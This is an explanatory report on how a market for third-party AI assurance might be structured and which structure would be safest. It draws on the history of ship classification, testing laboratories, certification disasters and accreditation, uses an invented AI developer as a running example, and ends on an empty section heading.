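# The market for third-party AI assurance: which structure is likely and which is safest

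## What third-party AI assurance is and how a market for it can be organised

Third-party AI assurance is the examination of AI systems, and of the companies that build them, by outside organisations whose findings other people rely on. Hospitals that buy AI software and insurers that price its risks both rely on such findings. They cannot see how the developer built or tested its product. The developer can, but it has a financial interest in a favourable finding. Food inspectors, product-testing laboratories and company auditors address the same problem in older industries.

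Third-party AI assurance is a young and uneven field. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the British market at more than 524. Yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the non-profits and government institutes that assess the most advanced models probably employ only a few hundred people for that work. A few large firms came to dominate both company auditing and credit rating. Whether AI assurance will become similarly concentrated, and whether that would be desirable, depends partly on what assurance providers sell and to whom.

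### One developer and its examiners

Tarn, an invented company, trains a large language model and sells access to it. Tarn wants to sell to a hospital group, which wants some proof that the model and the company are sound.

Tarn first hires an evaluator to test the model. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. In practice, most evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do. The evaluator's staff pick a danger, such as break-ins to hospital networks, and write tasks that a real intruder would have to complete. They try to get the best performance they can from the model, then attack the safeguards that Tarn has put around it. How much they learn depends on their access. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers, as any customer could. With deeper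 access, they may also read the model's intermediate reasoning or inspect its internal workings. The evaluator gives Tarn a measurement, perhaps 12 tasks completed out of 40, but deciding whether that is too many is a separate judgement.

Tarn has also promised, in a published safety policy, to test every model before its own staff use it and to let only a short list of employees handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In an audit, the auditor checks promises like these against access logs, test records and interviews, compares Tarn's practice with stated criteria, and issues an opinion. Brundage and colleagues call the narrower step of confirming a single claim "verification". The audit they propose for leading AI companies combines verification with evaluation, so the auditor's evidence could well include the evaluator's result of 12 out of 40. They want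 the auditor's report to state what it left out and why, and they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason.

Finally, the hospital group's purchasing department asks for a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certifier examines Tarn's management system and, if it conforms, attests that it does. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the trade's international vocabulary, which defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". An attestation is a statement that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, reproduces a note to that definition, under which the statement does not by itself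 give any legal guarantee. The hospital also learns nothing about the 12 tasks from a management-system certificate, because Tarn could have excellent procedures and still have a dangerous model.

Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent and impartial. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, explains in *Accreditation vs Certification* that certifiers must prove their competence to the accreditation body, much as their own clients must prove conformity to them. Tarn may never deal with the accreditation body. In September 2025, according to the UK government, UKAS was still only piloting accreditation for certifiers working to ISO/IEC 42001.

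Practitioners use these words loosely. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts. Some, especially those with a background in financial services, insisted that "audit" has a regulatory meaning and that nobody should use it casually. Others found it useful for explaining their services to clients. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from accounting, in which an audit looks at a system's outcomes, usually after release, while assurance also covers the process that produced them and aims at improvement. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, point out that much of what people call AI auditing lacks the independent oversight that auditing traditionally requires.

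"Third party" is the term with the least settled meaning. Groves and colleagues reserve it for reviewers who have no contract with the company they examine, which would make Tarn's paid auditor a second party. Kim and colleagues require only that assessors be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. For studying a market, it is more useful to count any outside organisation whose findings others rely on. This definition leaves open who pays the organisation, which is one of the things most worth investigating.

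### Describing the market

Five things define the structure of an assurance market: how many suppliers it has, how many buyers it has, how hard it is for a new supplier to enter, who chooses the assurer, and who pays.

Economists usually answer the question about suppliers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares of the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

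The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. Four firms with 25% each score 4 × 25² = 2,500, twenty firms with 5% each score 20 × 5² = 500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight. If one of four firms holds 70% and the others 10% each, the index is 5,200, more than double the score for four equal firms. American competition authorities generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

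The index depends on how the market is defined. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a teaching note (Snyder 2024), illustrates this with Jeff Bezos's 2020 testimony to Congress that Amazon accounted for less than 1% of a $25 trillion market. The market for AI assurance could also be defined too broadly. Suppose 200 equal firms sell some form of AI assurance. The HHI is 50, which suggests a very competitive market. If only four of them can test the most advanced models, and they split that work equally, the HHI for that work is 2,500. It is also unclear how to measure market share, because several evaluators are funded partly by donations, so their shares of revenue may be less informative than their shares of staff or completed assessments.

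No index covers the other questions. Entry may be hard because trained people are scarce, or because accreditation takes time and money that a small firm lacks. A more unusual barrier in AI is that an evaluator cannot do the deeper kinds of testing unless a developer gives it access, however good its staff are. Tarn would usually both choose and pay its auditor, but other arrangements are possible. A regulator could assign the auditor while Tarn still pays, or, as Brundage and colleagues suggest among other possibilities, insurers could pay or the whole industry could contribute to a common fund. Two markets with the same HHI can behave quite differently if the examined company picks its examiner in only one of them.

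### Rigor, capture and innovation

Market structure is interesting only for its effects, and three of them provide the test for every case, old or new.

An assurer is rigorous if it finds problems and reports them. The most direct evidence of rigor comes from comparing its verdicts with what later accidents or independent re-measurements reveal. When neither is available, a second auditor can repeat the work with the same access. Brundage and colleagues propose such repeat audits, along with a check on whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Auditors can agree and still be wrong, however, because they may share a blind spot. The problems an assurer has discovered are also evidence of rigor. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found faults in models before release that the developers then addressed, but nobody knows what share of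 the existing faults they found. A high pass rate is not evidence for or against rigor, since the clients may be careful or the examiners lenient.

An assurer is captured when its judgement bends towards the interests of those it examines. Strong evidence would be verdicts on the same fault that vary with who pays or how much business the client brings. Softened drafts are also evidence, as are assurers losing work after an unwelcome report. Dependence on a client is a warning sign but not proof. Dependence need not be financial. An evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer's permission to see the next model, and Brundage and colleagues think this may quietly pressure assessors to avoid findings that would jeopardise that access.

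Innovation in methods needs more attention in AI than in most trades, because tests become less useful over time. Once developers know a test, they can tune their models to it, and the score no longer measures what it did. Model capabilities also change within months, while traditional standards take years to revise. A new method that catches faults the old ones missed is good evidence of innovation, as is a shorter wait between the arrival of a new capability and a usable test for it. The number of new tools on sale is poor evidence. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm. The government also considers market incentives to invest in new assurance methods weak, and has set up an £11 million fund to partly compensate.

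These outcomes can conflict. A fixed procedure helps rigor by making audits easier to compare and harder to fudge, but some practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed felt that standards narrow audits and limit what they can find.

### Two markets

The AI assurance market covers two groups of companies, and the division between them is likely to matter a great deal. A handful of companies build the most capable models, while thousands of others build or buy ordinary AI products, such as software that sorts job applications or drafts clinic letters. Davis and colleagues describe an oligopoly of suppliers whose models are used in millions of such systems.

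Assessment of the most advanced models has very few possible buyers. The work requires rare skills and confidential access, and much of it has no settled standard. Assurance of ordinary products and company procedures has many buyers with more modest needs, and it can borrow far more from existing trades, including the same certifiers and the same style of management standard. The market for assessing advanced models could easily consolidate into a few providers while many still compete to assure ordinary products and procedures.

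The number of buyers also affects how independent an evaluator can be. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of annual fees. An evaluator that works only for leading developers may have too few clients to stay below either threshold, since five equal clients would each supply 20% of its fees. It could reduce this dependence by also working for ordinary companies, in which case some suppliers would serve both markets.

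The two kinds of work also depend on each other. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on somebody else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. Tests of a model in isolation, in turn, reveal little about failures that arise when a hospital connects it to patient records and busy staff start using it. Yet Davis and colleagues cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3% target the full system.

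### More assurers or fewer

More competition might improve the work, because sloppy assurers could lose clients and newcomers could offer better tests. If one firm failed, others could take over. Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of qualified auditors, partly to encourage innovation and a variety of methods and partly to avoid a single point of failure.

They also warn of shopping, in which a client looks for the assurer most favourable to it. This worry is serious even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Tarn has a real fault and each auditor has an independent 80% chance of objecting. A single auditor passes Tarn 20% of the time. If Tarn can learn the views of five auditors before hiring the most lenient, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten auditors it is 89%. The problem arises because Tarn can choose after learning what each auditor thinks,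 and because the hospital never hears about the refusals. Most of the effect goes away if a regulator chooses the auditor, or if every approach that Tarn makes is published.

The case for fewer assurers rests on reputation. A well-known firm with a hundred clients would lose more from being caught in one whitewash than it gains from any single fee. It can afford to turn a client away, and it can spread the cost of research over a lot of work. But a firm with few rivals may become complacent. If it fails badly, a regulator may hesitate to close it because its clients would have nowhere else to go. And if most of the market uses the same method, the same fault can go unnoticed everywhere. Economists have formally modelled both effects, mostly for credit rating.

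The rigor of audits depends a good deal on whether the people who rely on them can tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one, and whether they act on the difference. The number of firms probably matters less than either camp supposes. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the value of certification depends on whether surrounding institutions can price it into commercial choices. An insurer that lowers Tarn's premium after a rigorous audit, but not after a lenient one, gives auditors a reason to compete on rigor. If the hospital's purchasing department only needs a certificate for the file, twenty certifiers will compete on price and leniency, and a lone certifier will have little reason to be more rigorous.

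## Inspection and certification companies since 1828

The testing, inspection and certification (TIC) industry provides third-party assurance by examining ships, boilers, toys, grain and factories for people who cannot easily do so themselves. Several of its largest companies are more than a century old. Each started in response to a particular kind of loss, and at first the people who stood to lose usually paid for the inspections.

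### Who paid the first inspectors

Marine insurers in eighteenth-century London often had to price the risk on ships they had never seen. In 1760 customers of Lloyd's coffee house, where insurers met, formed a society that graded the hulls and equipment of ships and printed the grades in a book for subscribers. The insurers paid, and shipowners had no say. In the late 1790s the society began to grade ships largely by their age and place of building, and owners who were hurt by the change started a rival book. Neither book prospered, and in 1834 they merged into what is now Lloyd's Register. Its committee included owners as well as insurers, and it charged owners for surveys.

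Bureau Veritas (2026) dates its founding to 1828. It started in Antwerp as an office that told insurers about the condition of ships. SGS, now the largest company in the industry, goes back to 1878, when Henri Goldstück began inspecting grain shipments at the French port of Rouen. Merchants often disagreed about how much grain had arrived and in what state, and they paid Goldstück to weigh and examine it.

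Germany's TÜV companies descend from associations of steam boiler owners. After a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, local boiler owners formed an association that employed engineers to inspect its members' boilers and paid for the work from members' dues. Similar associations spread through the country, and governments came to accept their inspections in place of visits by state officials.

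In the United States, faulty electrical wiring was starting fires that insurers paid for. William Henry Merrill founded an electrical testing laboratory for insurers in 1894, according to UL Solutions' company history. Its successor, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), became a non-profit company in 1901 and published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903.

None of these inspectors had much of a reputation to protect when they started. People trusted them largely because of who employed them. A surveyor who passed a rotten hull cost his own employers money. The boiler engineers worked for all the local owners together, so no single owner could easily dismiss an engineer, and the owners knew that more explosions would bring stricter government control. Goldstück owned none of the grain and wanted more business from both sides of the trade.

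Over time, the parties being inspected came to pay most of the cost. Insurers could share a printed grade without paying for it, but a shipowner who needed the grade to get insurance had to pay the fee. Manufacturers likewise began paying UL for tests and for the right to use its label, because insurers and building inspectors asked for the label. There is a good economic case for charging whoever creates the need for an inspection, but this arrangement gave inspectors customers who would generally prefer to pass.

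### Growth by purchase

The large companies grew mostly by buying small ones. In 2025 Bureau Veritas bought nine businesses with combined annual revenue of about €96 million, an average of less than €11 million each, according to Bureau Veritas' *Sector-leading organic revenue growth of 6.5% in FY 2025* (2026). They included the largest independent toy-testing laboratory in Brazil, a company with three mineral-analysis laboratories in Chile, and a company that approves building work in London. Such a purchase brings staff, local clients and often national approvals that would take years to obtain from scratch.

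Majewski (2026), in *TIC Industry Analysis 2026*, used annual reports to count acquisitions by the ten largest companies. Eurofins, a laboratory group, made between 26 and 59 a year from 2019 to 2025. SGS averaged three a year until 2023, then made 11 in 2024. It made 19 in 2025, according to its *Message from the CEO*. La Télé's *SGS : chiffre d'affaires en hausse de 14,6 % au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports another 18 by 23 October 2026, and the acquired businesses had combined annual sales of more than CHF 150 million.

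Finance is part of the reason. Suppose a large listed group buys a family-owned laboratory that earns €1 million a year for €8 million, or eight times its earnings. If investors value the group at fourteen times its earnings, its market value rises by about €14 million even if nothing changes at the laboratory. Majewski lists this kind of arbitrage as one element of Eurofins's model, along with shared laboratory software and a network in which small sites send samples to large hubs.

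Stock market listings gave the companies money for acquisitions and shareholders who expected growth. Intertek listed in London in 2002 and Bureau Veritas in Paris in 2007. UL's commercial arm, UL Solutions, listed in New York in April 2024, when its non-profit parent sold about $946 million of shares. The parent, which develops safety standards, remains the majority owner, so its wealth depends partly on how much certification work UL Solutions sells.

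Private equity funds like the industry too. McGlashan (2026), in *Triton in talks to carve out Bureau Veritas' fuel testing and inspection*, attributes their interest to predictable revenues that rest on regulation. A test that the law requires every year is still needed in a recession. In October 2024 two funds took the Spanish company Applus+ off the stock market at a value of roughly €1.6 billion.

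### The failed merger and the deals that followed

The two largest companies, SGS and Bureau Veritas, were in talks to combine in January 2025. They confirmed the talks on 15 January (Bureau Veritas, *Statement*, 2025), and on 27 January SGS (2025) announced that the talks had ended without agreement. Neither company gave a reason. The best account is Bloomberg's *SGS, Bureau Veritas Said to Abandon $33 Billion Tie-Up Over Risk*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. They said SGS withdrew because it worried about the difficulty of integrating the two businesses and getting regulators' approval, a process that would have taken 12 to 15 months. SGS also doubted that all of Bureau Veritas's executives supported the deal. Bureau Veritas's chief executive was due to leave, and SGS's shares had fallen by about 8% after news of the talks broke.

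The merger between SGS and Bureau Veritas seems to have failed for reasons specific to the two companies. They expected to save more than €400 million a year, and Bureau Veritas said it still had a "strong belief in the value of consolidation". It had explored a merger with Intertek before turning to SGS, according to Fuels & Lubes' *SGS and Bureau Veritas end merger talks without agreement*.

Intertek then attracted the largest bid of the period. EQT, a private equity group, agreed in June 2026 to pay £60 a share, 59% above the price before its first approach. Intertek's *Recommended Final Cash Offer* values the shares at about £9.3 billion and the whole business, including debt, at about £10.7 billion. Shareholders approved the sale in August with 98.72% of the votes, according to Intertek's *Results of Court Meeting and General Meeting*. The deal had not closed by 20 November, when EQT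 was still adding co-investors, as Intertek's *Update on Equity Co-Investors (20 November 2026)* records. The sale does not by itself make the market more concentrated, because EQT is not merging Intertek with a rival. It may affect how rigorous Intertek's work is if EQT presses for higher margins, but it is too early for evidence of that.

In July 2025 SGS signed a contract to buy Applied Technical Services in the United States for about $1.3 billion. It completed the purchase, the largest in its history, in January 2026. UL Solutions agreed to buy Eurofins's electrical testing business for €575 million. Eurofins (2026) expected the unit, which it calls MET Labs, to earn more than €180 million that year with about 1,300 staff. UL Solutions (2026) announced completion by 1 October. A lawsuit by MET in the 1980s had helped end UL's privileged place in American workplace-safety law.

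In November 2026 UL Solutions also agreed to pay $350 million for Worldly, a software company that covers about 40,000 factories and holds exclusive rights to market the Higg Index, a set of sustainability measures used mainly in the clothing trade. secwatch.observer's *UL Solutions to acquire Worldly Holdings for $350M* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected completion date. Later that month ABC Bourse's *Advent International étudie le rachat de Bureau Veritas* (2026) reported that Advent, an American fund, was considering buying Bureau Veritas. Bureau Veritas said the same day that it was not in talks with Advent.

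### A small share of the world and a large share of a niche

Even after these acquisitions, the industry remains fragmented. SGS's *2025 Full Year Results* (2026) reports sales of CHF 6,945 million. Bureau Veritas had revenue of €6,466 million, and UL Solutions (2026) reported $3,053 million. The ten largest companies together earned $44 billion, which Majewski estimates at 25% of the work that companies and governments outsource.

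That percentage depends heavily on the estimate of the market's size. It fits SGS's estimate that the outsourced market was worth $160 billion in 2023 and would reach $190 billion by 2027. Bureau Veritas estimates that the entire market is worth about $230 billion and that only half of it is outsourced, which would give the top ten about 38%. No company dominates on either estimate, and Bloomberg reported that none held more than 5% of the total.

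None of the ten companies holds more than 5% of the market, and together they hold 25%, so they contribute at most 5 × 5² = 125 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Hundreds of smaller firms share the rest and add little, so the total is far below the 1,000-point threshold for moderate concentration.

Acquisitions have not obviously raised the large companies' market share either. The eight companies with continuous accounts grew by about 4.5% a year from 2019 to 2025, and SGS expects the outsourced market to grow by 4% to 5% a year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the market figure is a forecast, but it suggests that hundreds of acquisitions have done little more than help the large companies grow as fast as the market, partly because these companies also sell businesses.

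Small firms survive for several reasons. A laboratory near a mine or a port can return results quickly, and an inspector who knows the local building code has an advantage over a larger foreign rival. Accreditation usually covers particular tests, so a small firm with the right equipment can compete on equal terms for those tests without offering others. Many services also need little capital. Investment bank Stifel's *TIC White Paper* (2023) links the industry's fragmentation to pressure on prices, but adds that global companies dominate some end markets in some regions.

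Bureau Veritas' *The TIC market* shows how much concentration varies by segment. The company rates food testing, industrial inspection and management-system certification as highly fragmented, with many local competitors. Toy and textile testing is relatively concentrated. Government services, such as checks on goods bound for a country's customs, have four main providers. A narrower market could have fewer still. If only one of a country's hundred accredited laboratories is accredited to test child car seats, a maker of car seats faces a monopoly.

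For the same reason, the failed merger could have mattered much more than the global index suggests. Combining two companies with at most 5% each would have added no more than 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 points to the index, but Majewski thinks it would have left several lines of business with only two credible global providers. The smaller deals may similarly make each firm stronger in its own speciality while hardly changing global shares. Bureau Veritas has sold its food laboratories to a food-testing specialist and was in talks in June 2026 to sell its fuel testing for €470 million, while Eurofins sold its electrical laboratories to the company best known for electrical safety.

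Profit margins also suggest that a well-known mark can give a company considerable power in a market where its global share is tiny. UL Solutions' margin before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation was 25.9% in 2025. Majewski attributes this to pricing power, since American retailers, insurers and safety officials ask for the UL mark. TÜV SÜD, which does a lot of vehicle inspection at prices effectively set by the state, had an operating margin of 5.9%. The two measures of profit are not strictly comparable, and German costs are high, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

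### Ship classification as a club

Shipping is an example of a trade in which a small group of certifiers dominates and also cooperates. These certifiers, called classification societies, publish technical rules for ships. A society approves a ship's design, surveys its construction, and then inspects it every year, with a much more thorough survey every five years. A ship that meets the rules is "in class". The owner pays the society, and insurers, cargo owners and ports rely on the result. Many governments also let the societies issue official safety certificates on their behalf.

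Twelve societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), and according to Bureau Veritas they class more than 90% of the global fleet. If they shared 90% equally, their contribution to the index would be 12 × 7.5² = 675, which looks fairly competitive. If they acted as a single body, it would be 90² = 8,100. Neither number describes the market well, because the societies compete for clients but also agree on minimum technical requirements and decide who may join.

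Competition lets shipowners escape an unwelcome verdict. Suppose a surveyor finds that corrosion has thinned the steel in an old tanker and demands new plates. The repair may cost more than the ship will earn in the next few years. The owner can ask another classification society to take the ship on, and if it does, the first society loses the fees. Owners also change societies for better prices or service, so a move doesn't prove that the owner was looking for a more lenient surveyor.

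The tanker *Erika* moved from Bureau Veritas to the Italian classification society RINA in 1998. In November 1999 a RINA surveyor in Sicily noted corrosion but let the ship sail and postponed measuring its steel until January. On 12 December the ship broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA, the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total of pollution. The court found that RINA had renewed the ship's certificate on the basis of an inspection that fell below professional standards. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. RINA had to pay a fine of €175,000 and became jointly liable for about €200 million in damages.

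The *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002 with 77,000 tonnes of fuel oil, most of which escaped. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed the ship. Spain sued ABS in New York for about $1 billion and lost. In 2012 the appeal court held that Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS had been reckless. ABS had no contract with Spain, and the court did not think ordinary carelessness would make a classification society liable to a coastal state. How much a careless inspection costs a classification society therefore depends heavily on where the victims sue.

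After the *Erika* sank, both IACS and the European Union made it harder for shipowners to escape a demand for repairs by changing societies. Owners can still change, but EU rules require the old society to give the new one the ship's complete file, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has dealt with overdue surveys and repairs.

European port inspectors also provide an independent check. They board foreign ships, detain those they consider dangerous, and publish how often each society was responsible for the fault. Members of IACS have generally done better by this measure than small registers outside it. This is some of the better evidence in any industry that large certifiers can be more rigorous, but it is not conclusive, because careful owners may prefer the well-known societies.

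Many insurance and charter contracts require a ship to be in class with an IACS member, so societies outside the association struggle to win clients. The European Commission opened a competition case over concerns that IACS might have kept other societies out, excluded them from its technical working groups, and denied them the background documents needed to apply its rules. Without admitting a breach, IACS promised objective membership criteria, open working groups, access to its technical documents, and an independent board to hear appeals. In October 2009 the Commission made these promises legally binding and imposed no fine.

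The Indian, Croatian and Polish registers had all become full members by the end of 2011, so the earlier barriers appear to have kept out at least some societies that could meet an objective standard. Opening membership did not bring in many new members, though, and the same established societies still class most of the fleet.

### A dam in Brazil and a factory in Pakistan

Two disasters show how the risk to a certifier's reputation can fail to deter false certificates, even when the company is large and famous.

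On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale. Brazilian rules required engineers to declare periodically whether such a dam was stable, and Vale had paid the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD to do this. The subsidiary had declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had to assess whether the waste could suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid. Engineers express the margin as a factor of safety, which is the available strength divided by the load. A slope with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of failure. Specialists advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09. According to Brazilian prosecutors, another consultancy had been unwilling to accept such a low figure, and Vale gave the work to TÜV SÜD instead. The prosecutors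 also obtained an email from May 2018 in which a TÜV SÜD engineer warned colleagues that the dam might not pass and that Vale would press them to sign anyway.

In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged Vale and TÜV SÜD with environmental crimes. Federal prosecutors later took over the case. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. In 2022 the Brazilian government's anti-corruption office fined Vale 86 million reais for giving the mining regulator false information about the dam's stability. An expert panel that Vale had commissioned confirmed that the waste had liquefied. It also found that the dam's instruments had given no clear warning in the days before the collapse, which makes the calculation and the decision to accept 1.09 more important.

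In the other case, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people on 11 September 2012. Workers could not get out because exits were locked and windows had bars. Three weeks before the fire, RINA, the company that had classed the *Erika*, had certified the factory against SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. The factory was RINA's client, and RINA relied on a Pakistani subcontractor for the audit.

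A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death. Arson does not explain why so many people could not leave the building, and an SA8000 auditor should check that workers can get out. No court has held RINA liable. Survivors' groups and campaigners complained to the Italian government office that handles disputes under international guidelines for multinational companies, but the process ended without an agreement.

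According to the prosecutors, shopping explains part of the Brumadinho case. The more general problem is that a large company's reputation belongs to the whole group, while a local office or subcontractor makes the decision. Fees from one Brazilian dam were trivial to TÜV SÜD as a whole, but Vale was a very important client for the engineers who had to sign. The Brazilian unit had been an independent consultancy until TÜV SÜD bought it a few years earlier. A company that grows by buying others puts its trusted name on many such offices, and may do so faster than its head office can supervise them. The same worry would apply to a well-known AI auditor that expanded by buying small firms or hiring subcontractors.

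### Where new test methods came from

Insurers' own losses led to some of the industry's early innovation. UL's first standard addressed whether a fire door would hold in a real fire. Insurers paid for burnt warehouses, so they wanted to know the answer and had no reason to prefer an easy test.

Later improvements often followed a disaster, and outsiders did much of the research. During the Second World War, American yards welded ships together at great speed. Many of these ships developed cracks, and a few broke in two. A US government inquiry traced the problem to brittle steel, poor welds and design details that concentrated stress. The classification societies then tightened their requirements for steel, which was a good way to spread the new knowledge because a change in their rules reached every new ship they classed.

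Competition between societies also led them to improve their calculations, which let them approve hulls with less steel and saved shipbuilders money. Some of this was real progress, because older rules had required steel where it did no good. But critics feared that the societies were competing to approve the lightest hull. In 2006 IACS introduced common structural rules for tankers and bulk carriers, which largely ended this competition but also removed some of the societies' freedom to try different methods.

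Large companies also acquire new methods by buying the specialists who developed them. Bureau Veritas bought a Danish cybersecurity firm in 2025, and SGS bought two cybersecurity companies, Prescient Security and Netsentries. Such purchases can bring a good technique to far more clients than a small firm could reach, but they also make the number of services a large company offers a poor measure of how much it invents. Eurofins's shared software and central laboratories are innovations, but they mainly make existing tests cheaper and faster. Assessing the dam at Brumadinho instead required an agreed method for judging when mining waste might liquefy and a threshold that the client could not negotiate. The mining industry, investors and the United Nations published a global standard for such dams in August 2020, eighteen months after the collapse.

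## Accreditation and the European certifiers of medical devices

RINA was accredited for SA8000 audits when it certified the Karachi factory three weeks before the fire. Accreditation is the usual way to check certifiers, but it catches only some kinds of bad certifier. European governments eventually decided that the companies certifying medical devices needed stricter checks. Their reform closed most of the market for certifying these devices and then slowly reopened it.

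### The chain behind a certificate

Suppose a hospital in Japan is thinking of buying from Tarn, the invented developer, and asks for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The hospital has never heard of the British certifier that issued it, so its reasons for believing the certificate depend on four linked steps. A committee of experts wrote the standard. The certifier audited Tarn against it. UKAS, the British accreditation body, examined the certifier. Accreditors from other countries examined UKAS, and the Japanese accreditor agreed to treat UKAS's accreditations as equivalent to its own.

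Each examiner in the chain has to meet a standard too. ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for accreditation bodies. ISO/IEC 17021 covers certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products, and ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories.

Under ISO/IEC 17021, the accreditor reads the certifier's procedures, checks its auditors' qualifications, reviews a sample of client files and watches some audits. It also looks for conflicts of interest. A certifier may not act as a consultant on the management systems it certifies, and the person who did an audit may not grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 17065 requires a similar separation between evaluating a product and deciding whether to certify it.

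Laboratories face the most technical examination. They have to show that their methods work, trace their instruments back to recognised measurement standards, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. They also take part in proficiency tests, which are unusually good evidence of rigor because the organiser knows the right answer. For example, the organiser might send fifty laboratories identical paint samples containing a known amount of lead, and any laboratory that reports half that amount has clearly failed. Management-system auditors are not routinely tested this way, for example by being sent to a factory with a known number of locked exits.

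The accreditor does not repeat the certifier's work, so it would know little about Tarn itself. It also takes the standard as given, even if the standard has gaps, and does not routinely compare a certifier's verdicts with later accidents. The certifier usually pays the accreditor's fees, so the accreditor is in the same awkward position as the certifier, paid by the party it examines.

Until the end of 2025, two world associations ran the top-level recognition agreements between accreditors. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) dealt with accreditors of laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) with accreditors of certifiers, as IAAC's *International and Regional Accreditation Cooperations* explains. They have merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which began work on 1 January 2026 with its own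 recognition arrangement. The merger created a monopoly but removed little competition, because the two associations had covered different kinds of work and many accreditors belonged to both. But the same peers now run the top-level check for every kind of assurance.

The people who carry out that check work for other accreditors. They know the work better than any outsider would, but they have some reason to be lenient, because their own employers will be evaluated in turn.

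### One accreditor per country, or several

*Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires each EU member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, or to rely on another country's if its own would not be worth the cost. The body may not make a profit or compete with the certifiers it accredits or with other national accreditors. A French certifier therefore normally has to satisfy the French accreditor and cannot choose a more lenient one in another member state.

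In the United States, several accreditors compete for the same customers. If a certifier finds ANAB, one of the largest, too slow or too strict, it can apply to a rival such as the International Accreditation Service. Both belong to the global recognition arrangement, so a foreign buyer should in principle treat their accreditations as equivalent.

The European rule allows one accreditor per country so that certifiers can't shop for a lenient accreditor the way companies can shop for a lenient certifier. If certifiers could choose, lenient accreditors would win business from strict ones, and no one above them would be well placed to stop it. The drawback is that a certifier with a slow or unreasonable accreditor can't switch, and nobody can compare how two accreditors treat the same certifier. European Accreditation's *Position on the revision of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 on accreditation*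 (2025) argues for keeping the system because it has produced confidence and mutual recognition across Europe. European Accreditation is the association of these national monopolies, so its support is not surprising. There is little direct evidence that certifiers are more rigorous under a single accreditor than under competing ones, or the reverse.

A monopoly in each country also does not stop a manufacturer from choosing among countries, which turned out to be important for medical devices. If a Slovak certificate is valid in Spain, a Spanish company can use a Slovak certifier, and the strictness of the Spanish authorities hardly matters.

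### UL and its rivals after 1988

A regulator opened a concentrated market in American electrical testing. In the early 1970s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, began to require that a recognised laboratory approve certain equipment. Its rules gave two examples, UL and the insurer-owned Factory Mutual. Others could qualify in theory, but In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* recounts that the small firm MET Laboratories had to prove it was an organisation "such as" UL, and the rules set out no way to do so.

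A private laboratory sued, and in 1983 a court ordered OSHA to remove the two names, according to OSHA's *NRTL Program History and Background*. OSHA did not comply until 1988, when it deleted the names from 23 provisions and created a procedure by which any competent laboratory could become a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", or NRTL. UL had to go through the procedure too. It received only temporary recognition, for five years from June 1988, and then had to apply for renewal (OSHA, 1995). The temporary recognition let the market keep working while rivals entered.

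MET and another laboratory, ETL, were early entrants, and SGS and TÜV Rheinland later joined the programme. But when MET applied to widen its recognition in 1989, it did so for two standards that UL had written. UL Solutions' high profit margin almost four decades later suggests that customers did not see the marks as interchangeable, even though they were legally equal. In 2026 UL Solutions bought the Eurofins unit that had succeeded MET, the company that forced UL's market open to competitors.

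There is little public data on prices and market shares since 1988, or evidence on whether testing became stricter or more lenient. But the programme's design limits how lenient laboratories can be. Every laboratory tests a given product against the same published standard, which often specifies the temperature or voltage the product must withstand, and OSHA decides which laboratories may test. Both protections were weaker for European medical devices.

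### Fourteen certifiers and a fake hip

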